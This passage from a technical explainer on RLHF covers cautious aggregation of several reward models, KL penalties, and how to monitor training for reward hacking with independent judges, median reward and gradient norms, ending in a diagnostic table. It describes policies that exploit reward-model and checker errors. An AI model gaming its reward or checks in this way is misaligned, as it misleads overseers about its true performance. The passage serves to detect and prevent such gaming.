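Favouring uncertain answers makes sense if trying one reveals its true reward. But a fixed reward model repeats its errors, so the policy only learns to exploit them. The evidence that Hahami and colleagues cite also favours caution, although they ran no experiments of their own. According to their review, Coste and colleagues (2024) found that cautious ways of combining several reward models reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) also found benefits, but warned that the models can share errors, which disagreement between them can't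 reveal.

The cautious formula includes several existing rules as special cases. It gives the average score when β is large and the lowest score in the group when β is small. For normally distributed scores, it equals the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend this variance rule for small groups of models, with the multiple set to 1/(2β), but it goes wrong when β is small. If eight of ten models give a score of 2 and two give 0, the cautious formula at β = 0.1 gives 0.16, while the variance rule gives −1.6, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The coefficient for caution doesn't have to equal the KL penalty's, and it should usually be larger with the small β common in practice.

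### What to monitor

The most useful check is to score answers from successive checkpoints with a judge that played no part in training, and plot the scores against the KL divergence. The judge can be a group of people or a stronger model. A judge that also supplied the training labels would miss any errors it shares with the reward model. A win rate based on 400 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so small dips between checkpoints are weak evidence of a real decline. Choosing checkpoints by the judge's score favors those that benefit from its mistakes, so the final evaluation should use fresh prompts and, ideally, another judge.

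The same plot shows whether the penalty is worth having. The developer trains once with the penalty and once without, and compares the judge's scores at equal divergence. If the two curves coincide, the penalty works no better than stopping early at a chosen checkpoint. If the penalised curve is higher, the penalty improves the policy in a way that stopping early can't.

If the check is automatic, people need to read a sample of the answers it accepts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a faulty check, each of which removed the same number of errors. True accuracy after training differed by up to 38 percentage points between the two, but the score from the check was above 97% in both cases. The better repair removed a wrong answer that the model gave on many different problems.

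Two other signals, the median reward and the gradient norm, are easy to log. In the heavy-tailed example, the average reward rises from 2 to 202 while the median rises only from 1.41 to 1.42. The gradient norm rose in Ackermann and colleagues' unregularised runs when the policy began to exploit the judge's errors.

| Pattern as the divergence grows | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward and judge's score both rise | The reward is still a good guide | Continue |
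| Learned reward rises, judge's score is flat | The reward model has little more to teach | Stop, or collect new comparisons |
| Learned reward rises, judge's score falls | The policy is exploiting errors | Return to the best checkpoint, then retrain the reward model or raise β |
| Neither score changes | The policy is drifting in ways that don't affect reward | Raise β or stop |
| Average reward jumps, median hardly moves | A few extreme scores dominate | Read the top-scoring answers and consider a cap |
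| Automatic check near 100%, people find wrong answers | The check accepts errors | Repair the check, starting with errors that recur across problems |
| Gradient length rises sharply late in training | The policy may have found a narrow error | Read recent answers before continuing |
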